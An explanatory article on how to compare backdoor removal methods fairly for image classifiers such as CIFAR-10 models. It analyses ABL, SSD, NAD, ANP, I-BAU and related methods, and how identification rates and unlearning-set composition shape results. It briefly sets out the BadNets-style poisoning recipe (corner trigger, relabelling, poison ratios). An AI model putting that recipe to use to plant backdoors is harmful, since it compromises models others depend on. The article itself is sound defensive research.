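# How to compare backdoor removal methods fairly: identification rates, mixed unlearning sets and matched conditions

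## Backdoors, their removal, and what a comparison has to decide

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoor removal means erasing that behaviour from a model that already has it, ideally without harming its other abilities. Many removal methods have been proposed, but it is hard to tell which are better. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test backdoor defences, reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that differences in set-up make fair comparison nearly impossible.

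*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the first backdoored networks of this kind. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out data is high enough. A backdoored model passes this test because the held-out data contain no triggers. One of the paper's models read US street signs and mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a particular sticker was on them, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. Further training on other data can leave much of a backdoor in place. When Gu et al. retrained a backdoored US model on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

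### How an attacker makes one

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of this research, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Developers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Suppose an attacker can alter some of the training pictures. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this attack in which the attacker takes 500 pictures, turns 0.3% of the pixels in each white at the bottom right (about three pixels out of 1,024) and changes their labels to class zero, airplane. A developer unaware of this then trains a classifier in the usual way.

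During training, the network is shown cats, ships and frogs that all have a white corner and the label "airplane". Linking the corner to the label is much easier than learning what airplanes look like. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly networks learn poisoned and clean pictures. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and tracked the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss always fell faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was close to zero after two passes through the data. The trained network, called a victim model, classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels almost anything with a white corner an airplane.

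NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this patch-and-relabel method as the original form of the attack and lists later variants. Some attackers blend the trigger faintly into the picture. Clean-label attacks leave the labels unchanged. They usually need more poisoned samples but assume a less powerful attacker.

### Three numbers

The poison ratio is the share of the training data that the attacker altered. For example, altering 500 of 50,000 pictures gives a ratio of 1%. Li and colleagues found that a ratio of 0.5%, or 250 pictures, was enough for four of six attacks to succeed almost every time on CIFAR-10.

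Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, compares nine removal methods. One of its backdoored models was trained on CIFAR-10 with a semi-transparent patch on 10% of the training pictures. The model's clean accuracy was 86.71%, so it classified 8,671 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Its ASR was 96.38%, so it assigned about 8,674 of 9,000 triggered pictures to the target class. Aramandla's definition of ASR excludes the other 1,000 pictures because they already belong to that class. If they were included, a model with no backdoor would score around 10%.

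A removal method should lower the ASR without lowering clean accuracy. Aramandla treated this victim with Neural Attention Distillation, using 1,000 clean pictures. The ASR fell to 3.80%, so nearly all of the backdoor was gone, and clean accuracy fell by 4.57 points to 82.14%. Most published comparisons rely on pairs of numbers like this one, but the accuracy loss does not come only from removing the backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that seven of eight defences also reduced accuracy on a never-poisoned twin, a model trained by the same recipe with practically no poison in it.

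### Detecting poison, detecting a backdoor, removing it

The word "defence" covers three different tasks. Sample detection takes a dataset and produces a list of samples suspected of being poisoned. Activation Clustering, an early technique, groups training samples by the network's internal response to them, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate cluster. Model detection takes a trained model and classifies it as backdoored or clean. Removal takes a model known or suspected to be backdoored and produces a different model by pruning, retraining or fine-tuning it.

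Success at one job does not guarantee success at the next. A perfect list of poisoned pictures does not change the network's weights, and, as Li and colleagues point out, a developer who finds that a model is backdoored still has to clean it. Conversely, some removal methods never look for poisoned samples.

Many published defences both identify poisoned samples and remove the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), by Li and colleagues, first isolates suspicious samples during training and then makes the model unlearn them. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) introduced in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, finds the poisoned samples and trains a new model on the rest. Comparisons start to go wrong here because the final ASR of such a defence reflects both steps.

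### Two families of removal method

Aramandla sorts removal methods by the samples they need. ABL, Selective Synaptic Dampening and Poisoned Sample Sensitivity need samples that have been identified as poisoned, as does the simplest method, deleting those samples and retraining. Plain fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU need only clean samples. Poisoned samples contain the trigger, so they are direct evidence of what to remove. Methods that have only clean samples must target the backdoor indirectly, because those samples are evidence only of what the model should keep.

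To hold poisoned samples, a defender needs the training data and a way to search it, and someone who has downloaded a finished model usually has neither. Clean samples have to come from a source the defender trusts, and studies differ widely in how many they allow. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced I-BAU in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* and report that it still works with 100 clean samples, while all the other methods they tried failed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, give their fine-tuning methods 5% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, 25 times as many as in the I-BAU test.

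The division between the families is not always clear. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), one of the defences in the benchmark, uses only the model's weights and needs no samples of either kind. Catastrophic Forgetting, which fine-tunes the last layers of the network on clean data, appears among the clean-only methods in Aramandla's results but among the poison-using ones in the thesis's methodology chapter. The inconsistency is understandable because "clean data" can mean either a trusted set from elsewhere or the retained data, which is what remains of the training set after suspected samples are removed. Retained data still contain every poisoned sample that the search missed.

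### Why researchers assume an identification step

Suppose a researcher runs ABL and Poisoned Sample Sensitivity as published to see which is better at erasing backdoors. ABL isolates the training samples with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the data. Poisoned Sample Sensitivity flags samples by how strongly the network's response to them changes when the image is transformed. The two erasing procedures start from different samples, some of them wrongly flagged. If one method ends with a lower ASR, it may be better at erasing the backdoor, or it may only have identified the poisoned samples more accurately.

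Aramandla replaces the detection steps of the poison-using methods with a single synthetic identification step, because each method came with its own way of finding poison. The experimenter planted the poison and knows where it is, so they can easily build one unlearning set, the samples that every method receives as "poisoned", and choose how accurate it is. In Aramandla's example, 5,000 pictures carry the trigger and the identification rate is 80%, so each method gets 4,000 of those pictures mixed with 1,000 clean ones. The replacement doesn't seem unfair to ABL, since Li and colleagues say that other detectors could be used in place of its isolation step.

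The assumption allows a controlled comparison of removal steps, but it ignores, among other things, that real detectors do not make mistakes at random. When Zhao and Wressnegger were building HARVEY, their detector left most of the clean pictures of the *target class* among the suspects because it had learned to associate that class with the backdoor. Training on the remaining pictures gave a model with poor accuracy, so they had to add a stage to recover the clean ones. This problem does not appear when an experimenter draws 1,000 clean pictures at random, because the false alarms are then spread over all ten classes.

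The difficulty of detecting poisoned samples also depends on the attack, but an assumed identification rate doesn't reflect this. According to NIST, filtering the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, and worse against stealthy attacks. An 80% rate may therefore be modest for one attack and unattainable for another. Wu and colleagues found that, for most defences that filter samples, the remaining ASR rose with the poison ratio, and they suggest that the filters missed more poisoned samples. This is compatible with NIST's observation, because a detector can find a larger share of the poisoned samples and still miss more of them. For example, a detector that finds half of 500 poisoned samples misses 250, while one that finds 90% of 5,000 misses 500.

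Random draws are realistic in one situation. Goel and colleagues describe a developer who checks a random part of the training data with an expensive, reliable procedure, so the poison found is a random sample of all the poison. This reasonably justifies the assumption at low identification rates, but it is less convincing at high ones. Checking 5,000 of 50,000 pictures finds only about a tenth of the poison, and the developer would have to check 80% of the dataset to find 80% of it.

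Finally, a study that assumes the detection step cannot show which detector works well with which removal method. Aramandla leaves that pairing to future work. *Delta-Influence* (2024) comes closer to testing it, using a detector that traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training samples responsible. The study compares this detector with five others and applies five unlearning algorithms to the samples it identifies.

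### What a comparison can answer

Behind the phrase "the best removal method" there are at least three questions, and they call for different experiments.

Somebody developing removal algorithms will want to know which removal step works best when every method gets the same samples. A synthetic unlearning set is the right tool for this, but only for comparing methods that use such a set. The result applies only to the mixture of poisoned and clean samples tested, and it doesn't show how well a method would work on samples flagged by a real detector.

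A developer who has to clean up a suspect dataset cares about the complete pipeline, from raw data to a usable model. A comparison for this purpose should therefore run each method with its own detector, so that detection errors affect the result. Zhao and Wressnegger compare HARVEY this way with four other defences that also need no clean reference set, using the settings proposed in each defence's own paper. HARVEY kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 2% in the worst case. Because this result measures detection and retraining together, the final ASR alone does not show which of them was responsible.

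The remaining question is which method suits a defender with given resources, and it is the only one that compares the two families directly. Aramandla's patch attack at a 10% poison ratio shows how much the answer depends on those resources. When 80% of the unlearning set was poisoned, ABL left an ASR of 1% and a clean accuracy of 90%. At 20%, it left an ASR of 98%. Neural Attention Distillation, with 100 clean pictures and no poisoned ones, reduced the ASR to 6.40%, but clean accuracy was only 79.23%. There is no common measure for comparing a set of 5,000 suspected pictures with 100 trusted ones, so it would be odd to call either method better in general. A defender with a good detector would pick ABL here, but not one with a bad detector or no access to the training data.

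A single experiment rarely answers all three questions, because they require conflicting setups. Giving every method the same samples leaves out the detectors, which are half of what a pipeline comparison should test. If each method keeps its own detector, we can't tell how much of the result is due to the removal step. Running more experiments doesn't solve this problem. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, but some of their defences start from a poisoned dataset and others from a finished model plus clean samples, so a gap between two scores could come from either the inputs or the methods. Abad and colleagues, who ran more than 3,000 experiments, say they follow no single threat model (a fixed account of what attacker and defender know and control), since each defence makes its own assumptions.

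## What each removal method does with the samples it is given

An imperfect unlearning set misses some poisoned samples and includes some clean ones by mistake. In the earlier example of 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and an 80% identification rate, the unlearning set includes 1,000 clean pictures, and the 1,000 poisoned pictures that the search missed make up 2.2% of the retained data. How much harm each error does depends on what a method computes from its samples, so the published formulas allow predictions before any experiment.

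In the formulas below, $D$ is the whole training set, $U$ the unlearning set, $R$ the retained data and $C$ a set of clean samples. The loss on one sample, $\ell$, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the sample's label, and $L_S(\theta)$ is the average loss over a set $S$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training lowers $L_D$ by gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes that each reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through the data.

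### Deleting the samples

Remove and retrain throws $U$ away and trains a model on the rest:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta L_R(\theta)$$

Aramandla uses retraining as a baseline and lets it start either from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. In privacy research, where users ask a company to forget their data, retraining is the gold standard because the list of samples to forget is complete. Goel and colleagues point out that retraining is not the gold standard for removing poison, since a developer will rarely find all of it. The formula does nothing to counter the poisoned pictures still in $R$, so the new model learns the trigger from them just as the old one did.

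The important number here is how many poisoned pictures are left over. Li and colleagues note that some strong attacks succeed with only 50 or 100. To leave no more than 100, a search would have to find 98% of 5,000 poisoned pictures, but only 80% of 500. Goel and colleagues, who worked with 500, saw no benefit from retraining when less than 80% were found.

False alarms should matter much less, because each one removes only one clean example from the new model's training data. In one test, Li and colleagues flagged 10,000 pictures in a dataset with 5,000 poisoned ones, so at least half of the flagged pictures were clean. A model retrained without the flagged pictures had a clean accuracy of 86.02%, slightly above the victim's 85.43%, and an ASR of 11.21%, compared with the victim's 100%. When they flagged only 500 pictures, at least 4,500 poisoned ones stayed in the data and the retrained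 model's ASR was still 100%. False alarms could do more damage if they were concentrated in one class, as they were with HARVEY's detector.

### Gradient ascent on the samples

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) trains on the flagged samples in reverse. In its first stage, which lasts 20 epochs, it isolates them by minimising the average over $D$ of

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

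While a picture's loss is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Once the loss drops below 0.5 the sign flips, and the next step pushes the loss back up. Clean pictures therefore hover around the threshold, but the loss on poisoned ones falls so quickly that they slip below it. ABL then moves the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss into $U$. In a comparison with a synthetic unlearning set this whole stage drops out, and only the second one remains:

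$$\min_\theta \; L_R(\theta) - L_U(\theta)$$

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on $U$, so the technique is called gradient ascent. If $U$ contains a picture of a cat with a white corner, labeled "airplane", ascent makes the model less likely to predict "airplane" on pictures with that corner.

Missed poison appears in the first term, where it works against forgetting the trigger. Found and missed pictures carry the same trigger and label, so their gradients should be similar, and the two effects can be compared by their shares of each average. At an 80% identification rate, found poison makes up 0.8 of the average over $U$ and missed poison only 0.022 of the average over $R$, so the push to forget is about 36 times as strong as the push to remember. At a 20% rate, the shares are 0.2 and 0.089, and the push to forget is only a little more than twice as strong. ABL should therefore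 tolerate a lot of missed poison, but not an unlimited amount. Li and colleagues found that it still worked with half of the training data poisoned, although it had isolated only 500 pictures.

The schedule they actually ran may be even more tolerant. After isolating the 500 pictures, they trained for 60 epochs on the full dataset, including the poison, to recover clean accuracy. They then unlearned for the last 20 epochs at a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate. Aramandla's version also fine-tunes first and then performs ascent on the flagged samples. Because ascent comes last, no later training can bring the backdoor back.

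False alarms are a more serious problem for ascent. If $U$ contains an ordinary cat labelled "cat", raising its loss makes the model worse at recognising cats. The loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) uses this effect to find suspicious neurons by performing ascent on clean samples, and its algorithm stops only when clean accuracy has fallen to a preset floor.

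The effect of a few false alarms is harder to predict. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the model's score for the label has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the label. A sample that the model has learned almost perfectly therefore has almost no gradient at first. If the model fits poisoned pictures more tightly than clean ones, each false alarm will start with a larger gradient than each poisoned picture. But the gradients from poisoned pictures all act against the same link, from the trigger to the target class, while those from false alarms in ten classes point in different directions and partly cancel out. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

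False alarms should lower clean accuracy. They should also slow the fall in ASR, because they take the place of poisoned pictures in $U$. Li and colleagues saw the loss of accuracy when they isolated up to 20% of the data instead of 1%. In the full formula, the clean pictures in $R$ give some protection, but an implementation that performs ascent on $U$ alone has to rely on small steps and on stopping in time.

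### Unlearning and relearning in turns

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, add a repair step. This is the method that Aramandla calls Poisoned Sample Sensitivity, or PSS. The 5% of pictures most sensitive to rotation and distortion count as poisoned and the 20% least sensitive count as clean. The method leaves the other 75% alone. Removal then alternates between two steps, each lasting one epoch:

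$$\text{unlearn: } \min_\theta \; -L_U(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{relearn: } \min_\theta \; L_C(\theta)$$

The unlearning step is the same gradient ascent as in ABL. Chen and colleagues tested unlearning and relearning separately over 20 epochs. Unlearning alone removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy kept falling. Relearning alone preserved clean accuracy but barely weakened the backdoor. Alternating the two gave good, stable results on both measures.

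As published, the method misses at least half of the poisoned pictures by design, because it flags only 5% of the data and Chen and colleagues poisoned 10%. This does little harm as long as the missed pictures fall into the 75% of the data that neither step uses.

A comparison with a synthetic unlearning set has no such middle group, so the experimenter must decide what $C$ is. If $C$ is all of $R$, each round at an 80% identification rate performs ascent on 4,000 poisoned pictures to forget the trigger, then ordinary training on the 1,000 missed ones, which teaches it again. At a 20% rate, each round performs ascent on 1,000 poisoned pictures and ordinary training on 4,000. If $C$ is a set of verified clean samples, missed poison is not used in either step. Two studies of "PSS" could therefore report different effects of missed poison only because they defined $C$ differently.

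Relearning helps with false alarms. In the 80% case, each round damages the model on 1,000 clean pictures and then trains it on 44,000 others, so most of the lost accuracy should return. But relearning can't replace evidence about the trigger. When most of $U$ is clean, unlearning mostly causes damage that relearning then repairs, and progress against the backdoor should be slow.

### Dampening parameters

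Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training at all. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it for privacy requests, on the idea that some parameters of a network are specialised for the samples to be forgotten. They measure the importance of parameter $i$ for a set $S$ by an entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared gradient:

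$$F_i(S) = \text{average over } S \text{ of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that a small change in the parameter would change the model's predictions on $S$ a lot. SSD compares the importance for the unlearning set with the importance for the whole training set, and shrinks a parameter if the ratio exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{F_i(U)}{F_i(D)}, \qquad \text{if } \rho_i > \alpha: \quad \theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda}{\rho_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i$$

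With $\lambda = 1$, a parameter that is 20 times as important for $U$ as for $D$ shrinks to a twentieth of its value. Parameters below the threshold don't change. According to Foster and colleagues, the method doesn't delete every parameter that matters for $U$ because most parameters matter for both sets, and deleting them would ruin the model.

An idealised case shows what false alarms do to this ratio. Suppose that one parameter affects only the recognition of the trigger, so that its importance is $P$ on every poisoned picture and zero on every clean one. If a share $q$ of the unlearning set is poisoned and the poison ratio is $r$, then

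$$\rho = \frac{qP}{rP} = \frac{q}{r}$$

At a poison ratio of 10%, the backdoor parameter has a ratio of 10 when the whole unlearning set is poisoned, 8 when 80% of it is and 2 when 20% is. A parameter that matters only for clean pictures has a ratio of $(1-q)/(1-r)$, which rises from 0 to 0.89 over the same range. The gap between the parameters SSD should shrink and those it should leave alone therefore narrows from 10 to about 1.1. A threshold of 5 would select the backdoor parameter in the first two cases but miss it in the third. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would select it in the third case too, but SSD would then shrink it only by half. In a real network, the lower threshold would also select parameters that matter for both clean and poisoned pictures.

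By the same calculation, the best threshold depends on the attack. At a poison ratio of 1%, the three values are 100, 80 and 20, ten times the earlier values. This fits Aramandla's experience that no standard setting worked across configurations.

The ratio doesn't depend on how much poison the search missed, because the denominator covers the whole training set, which holds the same poisoned pictures whether or not anyone found them. Foster and colleagues chose $D$ over $R$ to save computation, arguing that the set to forget is usually so small that the two give nearly the same values. That isn't true for a parameter that serves only the backdoor, because its importance for $R$ would be zero after a perfect search. Using $D$ therefore limits how high the ratio can go.

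SSD should therefore need only enough poisoned images to estimate the average reasonably well. The argument requires a few parameters to have far higher ratios than the rest, and Goel and colleagues found such parameters in a poisoned network. When they instead swapped labels between two classes, they found no such extreme ratios, and SSD failed to undo the effect of the swap.

### Methods that use only clean samples

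Inspecting a dataset by hand yields verified clean samples and verified poisoned ones. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, observes that existing defences keep only one of the two kinds. The methods in this group keep the clean samples. None of their formulas contains $U$, so errors in $U$ can't affect them directly.

Fine-tuning starts from the victim's parameters and continues ordinary training on $C$ to lower $L_C(\theta)$. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied it as a defence in *Fine-Pruning* and found a reason it can fail. In the backdoored networks they examined, some neurons responded to the trigger but had outputs close to zero on clean inputs. If a neuron's output is exactly zero on every sample in $C$, the gradient for its weights is also zero, so gradient steps on $L_C$ leave them unchanged.

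Liu and colleagues remove dormant neurons before fine-tuning the network. They rank the neurons by average activation on clean data and delete them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far. An attacker who knows this can defeat the pruning by training the network to use the same neurons for clean inputs and for the trigger. But fine-tuning can change those neurons because they are active on clean data.

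Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the victim twice. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, first fine-tune a copy of it on $C$ and call this copy the teacher. They then train the original victim, the student, to classify $C$ correctly and to match the teacher's internal activity. At several layers $l$, an attention map $A^l$ records how strongly the network responds at each position in the image, adding up the squared activations of all channels there. The student minimises

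$$L_C(\theta) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\lVert \frac{A^l_{\text{teacher}}}{\lVert A^l_{\text{teacher}} \rVert} - \frac{A^l_{\text{student}}}{\lVert A^l_{\text{student}} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

averaged over the pictures in $C$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching term. The teacher need not be free of the backdoor. With 5% of the training data, fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 37.36% over six attacks, and NAD left 7.22%.

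Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) makes dormant neurons reveal themselves. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scale each neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$ up or down by a small fraction, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on clean data. Backdoored networks broke down under smaller changes than a clean one, and mostly answered with the target class although no picture carried a trigger. The likely reason is that the changes wake up neurons that normally respond only to the trigger. ANP then gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

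$$\min_{m} \left[ a\, L_C(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-a) \max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \le \epsilon} L_C\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big) \right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies all the weights of a neuron by that neuron's value. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, the second keeps it stable under the worst small changes $\delta$ and $\xi$, and $a$ balances the two. At the end ANP sets the weights of all neurons with a low mask value to zero. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons to mask, which is why Wu and Wang could work with 500 clean pictures.

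I-BAU, the method of Zeng and colleagues, looks for a trigger instead of a neuron:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le c} \; H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches for one pattern $\delta$ of limited size $c$ that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean pictures at once. The outer step changes the model so that it gives the correct labels $y_i$ in spite of the pattern. Simply alternating the two steps turned out to be unstable, with very different ASRs from one run to the next. One problem is that the best pattern changes whenever the model does. I-BAU therefore computes the gradient

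$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_\delta H$$

whose second part accounts for the way the pattern responds to a change in the parameters. If the search for $\delta$ reached a point where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, that part would vanish. In practice the search stops early, so it matters.

### When the clean set is not clean

All four methods depend on $C$ being clean. If $C$ comes from a trusted source, missed poison doesn't affect them. But if an experimenter draws $C$ from the retained data $R$, it can include poisoned samples that identification missed. In the running example, a random draw of 1,000 pictures from $R$ would contain about 22 poisoned ones.

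A much smaller number of poisoned samples can be enough to make a defence fail. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested I-BAU with 1,000 pictures of German traffic signs as its clean set. When all of them were clean, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 97.4% to 12.58%. When 8 were poisoned, the ASR after treatment was 81.82%. For Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, the ASR after treatment rose from 18.83% with no poisoned pictures to 62.67% with 30.

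Their explanation is that both methods add a pattern to some pictures and train the model to label them correctly, while a poisoned picture trains it to give the wrong label. I-BAU adds the pattern to fewer pictures, so a handful of poisoned ones can outweigh them.

That test did not include the other three methods, but their formulas suggest a similar result. Fine-tuning on a contaminated set is ordinary training on a small poisoned dataset. In NAD, the teacher learns from the poisoned samples, and the student then learns from both those samples and the teacher.

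The first term of ANP's objective now counts the target class as the correct answer for triggered pictures, so pruning the neurons that detect the trigger increases that term. If pruning them raises the loss on each of 22 poisoned pictures from 0 to 5, the average loss over 1,000 pictures rises by 0.11, which may be enough to stop ANP from pruning them. ANP should be less vulnerable to poisoned pictures than the other methods in one respect, because it can only switch neurons off and can't train new responses to the trigger.

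False alarms are nearly harmless to this group even when $C$ comes from $R$, since they only leave fewer clean pictures to draw from.

### The predictions side by side

The last two columns are untested predictions from the formulas. They assume that false alarms are a random sample of the clean data.

| Method | Samples it uses | Predicted sensitivity to missed poison | Predicted sensitivity to false alarms |
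|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | Retained data | High: the new model relearns the trigger | Low: slightly less training data |
| ABL | Unlearning set, with or without retained data | Low, until missed poison rivals found poison in the loss | High for clean accuracy, especially with ascent on the unlearning set alone |
| PSS | Unlearning set and a set for relearning | High if it relearns on retained data, low if on verified clean samples | Moderate: relearning restores accuracy, but removal slows down |
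| SSD | Unlearning set and importance values for all training data | Low: the ratio doesn't depend on it | High at a fixed threshold |
| Fine-tuning | Clean set | None with a trusted set, high if the set comes from retained data | Almost none |
| NAD | Clean set | None with a trusted set, high if the set comes from retained data | Almost none |
| ANP | Clean set | None with a trusted set, moderate if the set comes from retained data | Almost none |
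| I-BAU | Clean set | None with a trusted set, very high if the set comes from retained data | Almost none |

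## Specifying the unlearning set: recall, precision and size

Missed poison and clean samples flagged by mistake harm different removal methods, but a reported identification rate of 80% doesn't show how common each error is. Even if 80% is the share of the poison that was found, the unlearning set could contain no clean samples or thousands of them.

Four counts remove the ambiguity. Let the training set hold $N$ samples, of which the attacker poisoned $M$. The unlearning set holds $K$ samples, of which $T$ are truly poisoned. Then

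$$\text{recall} = \frac{T}{M}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{T}{K}, \qquad \text{poisoned share of the retained data} = \frac{M-T}{N-K}$$

Low recall means the unlearning set misses many poisoned samples ($M-T$), and low precision means it includes many clean ones ($K-T$). Both fractions have the numerator $T$, so precision divided by recall equals $M/K$. For a given $M$, choosing any two of recall, precision and size therefore determines the third.

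Size also sets limits, because $T$ can't be larger than $K$ or $M$:

$$\text{recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{K}{M}\right), \qquad \text{precision} \le \min\left(1, \frac{M}{K}\right)$$

If an unlearning set is half the size of the poisoned set, its recall cannot exceed 50%, and if it is twice the size, its precision cannot exceed 50%. *MADE* (2024), a paper on backdoors in models of graph data, marks these limits in its plots, which makes the results much easier to judge. But its printed formulas for the limits are wrong, because they invert the ratios and take the larger of two values instead of the smaller.

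### Three meanings of "rate"

Aramandla always makes the unlearning set as large as the number of samples the attacker poisoned ($K = M$), so recall and precision are equal. The thesis defines the identification rate once as the share of the poison that the search recognises (recall) and once as the share of the supplied samples that are poisoned (precision). These definitions agree only because $K = M$. The thesis also describes the 20% rate as 80% of the clean samples being mistaken for poison. Taken literally, that would be 36,000 pictures at a 10% poison ratio, but a set built this way would contain only 4,000 clean pictures.

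In Goel and colleagues' pure subset, every sample is poisoned, so precision is always 1, $K$ equals $T$, and the rate is recall. They draw the subset at random from all the poison and mention false positives only as a complication for future work. Other researchers use the same construction under different names. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) calls recall the "discovery rate" and varies it from 10% to 100%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses as little as 10% of the corrupted data. At 100%, the pure subset and the fixed-size mix are the same set. The benchmark *MUBox* (2025) tests only this case, since it assumes the model's owners have already identified the poisoned data.

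Li and colleagues define ABL's "isolation rate" as $K/N$, the share of the whole training set that goes into the unlearning set, and normally set it to 1%. This rate describes only the size of the unlearning set, while $T$ depends on how well the isolation works. At a poison ratio of 10%, an isolation rate of 1% gives a recall of at most 10%, even if every isolated picture is poisoned.

A "20% rate" on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned pictures could therefore mean any of three sets:

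- 1,000 poisoned and 4,000 clean pictures (Aramandla)
- 1,000 poisoned pictures and nothing else (Goel and colleagues)
- 10,000 pictures, at least half of them clean, which may include all of the poison (Li and colleagues, who tested isolation rates up to 20%)

Recall cannot be measured in some studies. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) presents a method that corrects a backdoored model's behaviour during deployment, using a stream of inputs flagged by a detector. The experiments simulate an imperfect detector by making 90% or 80% of the stream poisoned. Those percentages are precision, and there is no fixed set of poisoned samples against which to measure recall. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who no longer has the training data and instead uses a small proxy set of similarly corrupted samples. $T/M$ is undefined for such a set, and there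 are no retained data to contaminate.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

With $N$ = 50,000, the constructions give the following sets. The isolation share doesn't determine $T$, so its rows show limits.

| Poison ratio | Construction | Rate | Poisoned in set ($T$) | Clean in set ($K-T$) | Missed ($M-T$) | Retained data ($N-K$) | Poisoned share of retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fixed-size mix | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 2.2% |
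| 10% | Fixed-size mix | 20% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 45,000 | 8.9% |
| 10% | Pure subset | 80% | 4,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 46,000 | 2.2% |
| 10% | Pure subset | 20% | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 49,000 | 8.2% |
| 10% | Isolation share | 1% | at most 500 | 0 or more | at least 4,500 | 49,500 | at least 9.1% |
| 1% | Fixed-size mix | 80% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 49,500 | 0.20% |
| 1% | Fixed-size mix | 20% | 100 | 400 | 400 | 49,500 | 0.81% |
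| 1% | Pure subset | 80% | 400 | 0 | 100 | 49,600 | 0.20% |
| 1% | Pure subset | 20% | 100 | 0 | 400 | 49,900 | 0.80% |
| 1% | Isolation share | 1% | at most 500 | 0 or more | 0 or more | 49,500 | 0% or more |

At the same identification rate, the mix and the pure subset leave almost the same retained data, so a method that deletes the unlearning set and retrains should perform about equally well with either. The choice matters more for gradient ascent, which unlearns up to 4,000 clean pictures with the mix and none with the pure subset. Two papers could therefore report the same rate but rank retraining and ABL, which uses gradient ascent, differently.

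The last row is a special case in which the isolation share equals the poison ratio, so $K$ equals $M$. ABL's set is then a fixed-size mix, except that its accuracy depends on the isolation step. Li and colleagues also tested this case, and ABL cut the ASR of the BadNets attack from 99.52% to 3.01%.

$M$ also has to be counted carefully. In discussing the results, Aramandla gives 450 poisoned pictures at the 1% ratio, although 1% of 50,000 is 500. The smaller number is 1% of the 45,000 pictures outside the target class, so the attack may have skipped that class. Other experiments include it. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that some poisoned pictures may already have the right label. If an attacker picks 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at random and labels them all "airplane", about 50 will already be airplanes. Those pictures contain the trigger and count towards $M$, but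 they have no wrong label to correct.

### How hard a given percentage is

An identification rate that is hard for a detector to reach can make removal easy. To produce the pure subset at 80%, a detector would have to find 4,000 poisoned images without a single false alarm among 45,000 clean ones. Few real detectors could do that, but the result is the most convenient input for a removal method. When the poison ratio is 10%, ABL's 1% share makes detection easier and removal harder, because the detector only has to find the 500 most obvious cases and the removal step has to deal with at least 4,500 that remain.

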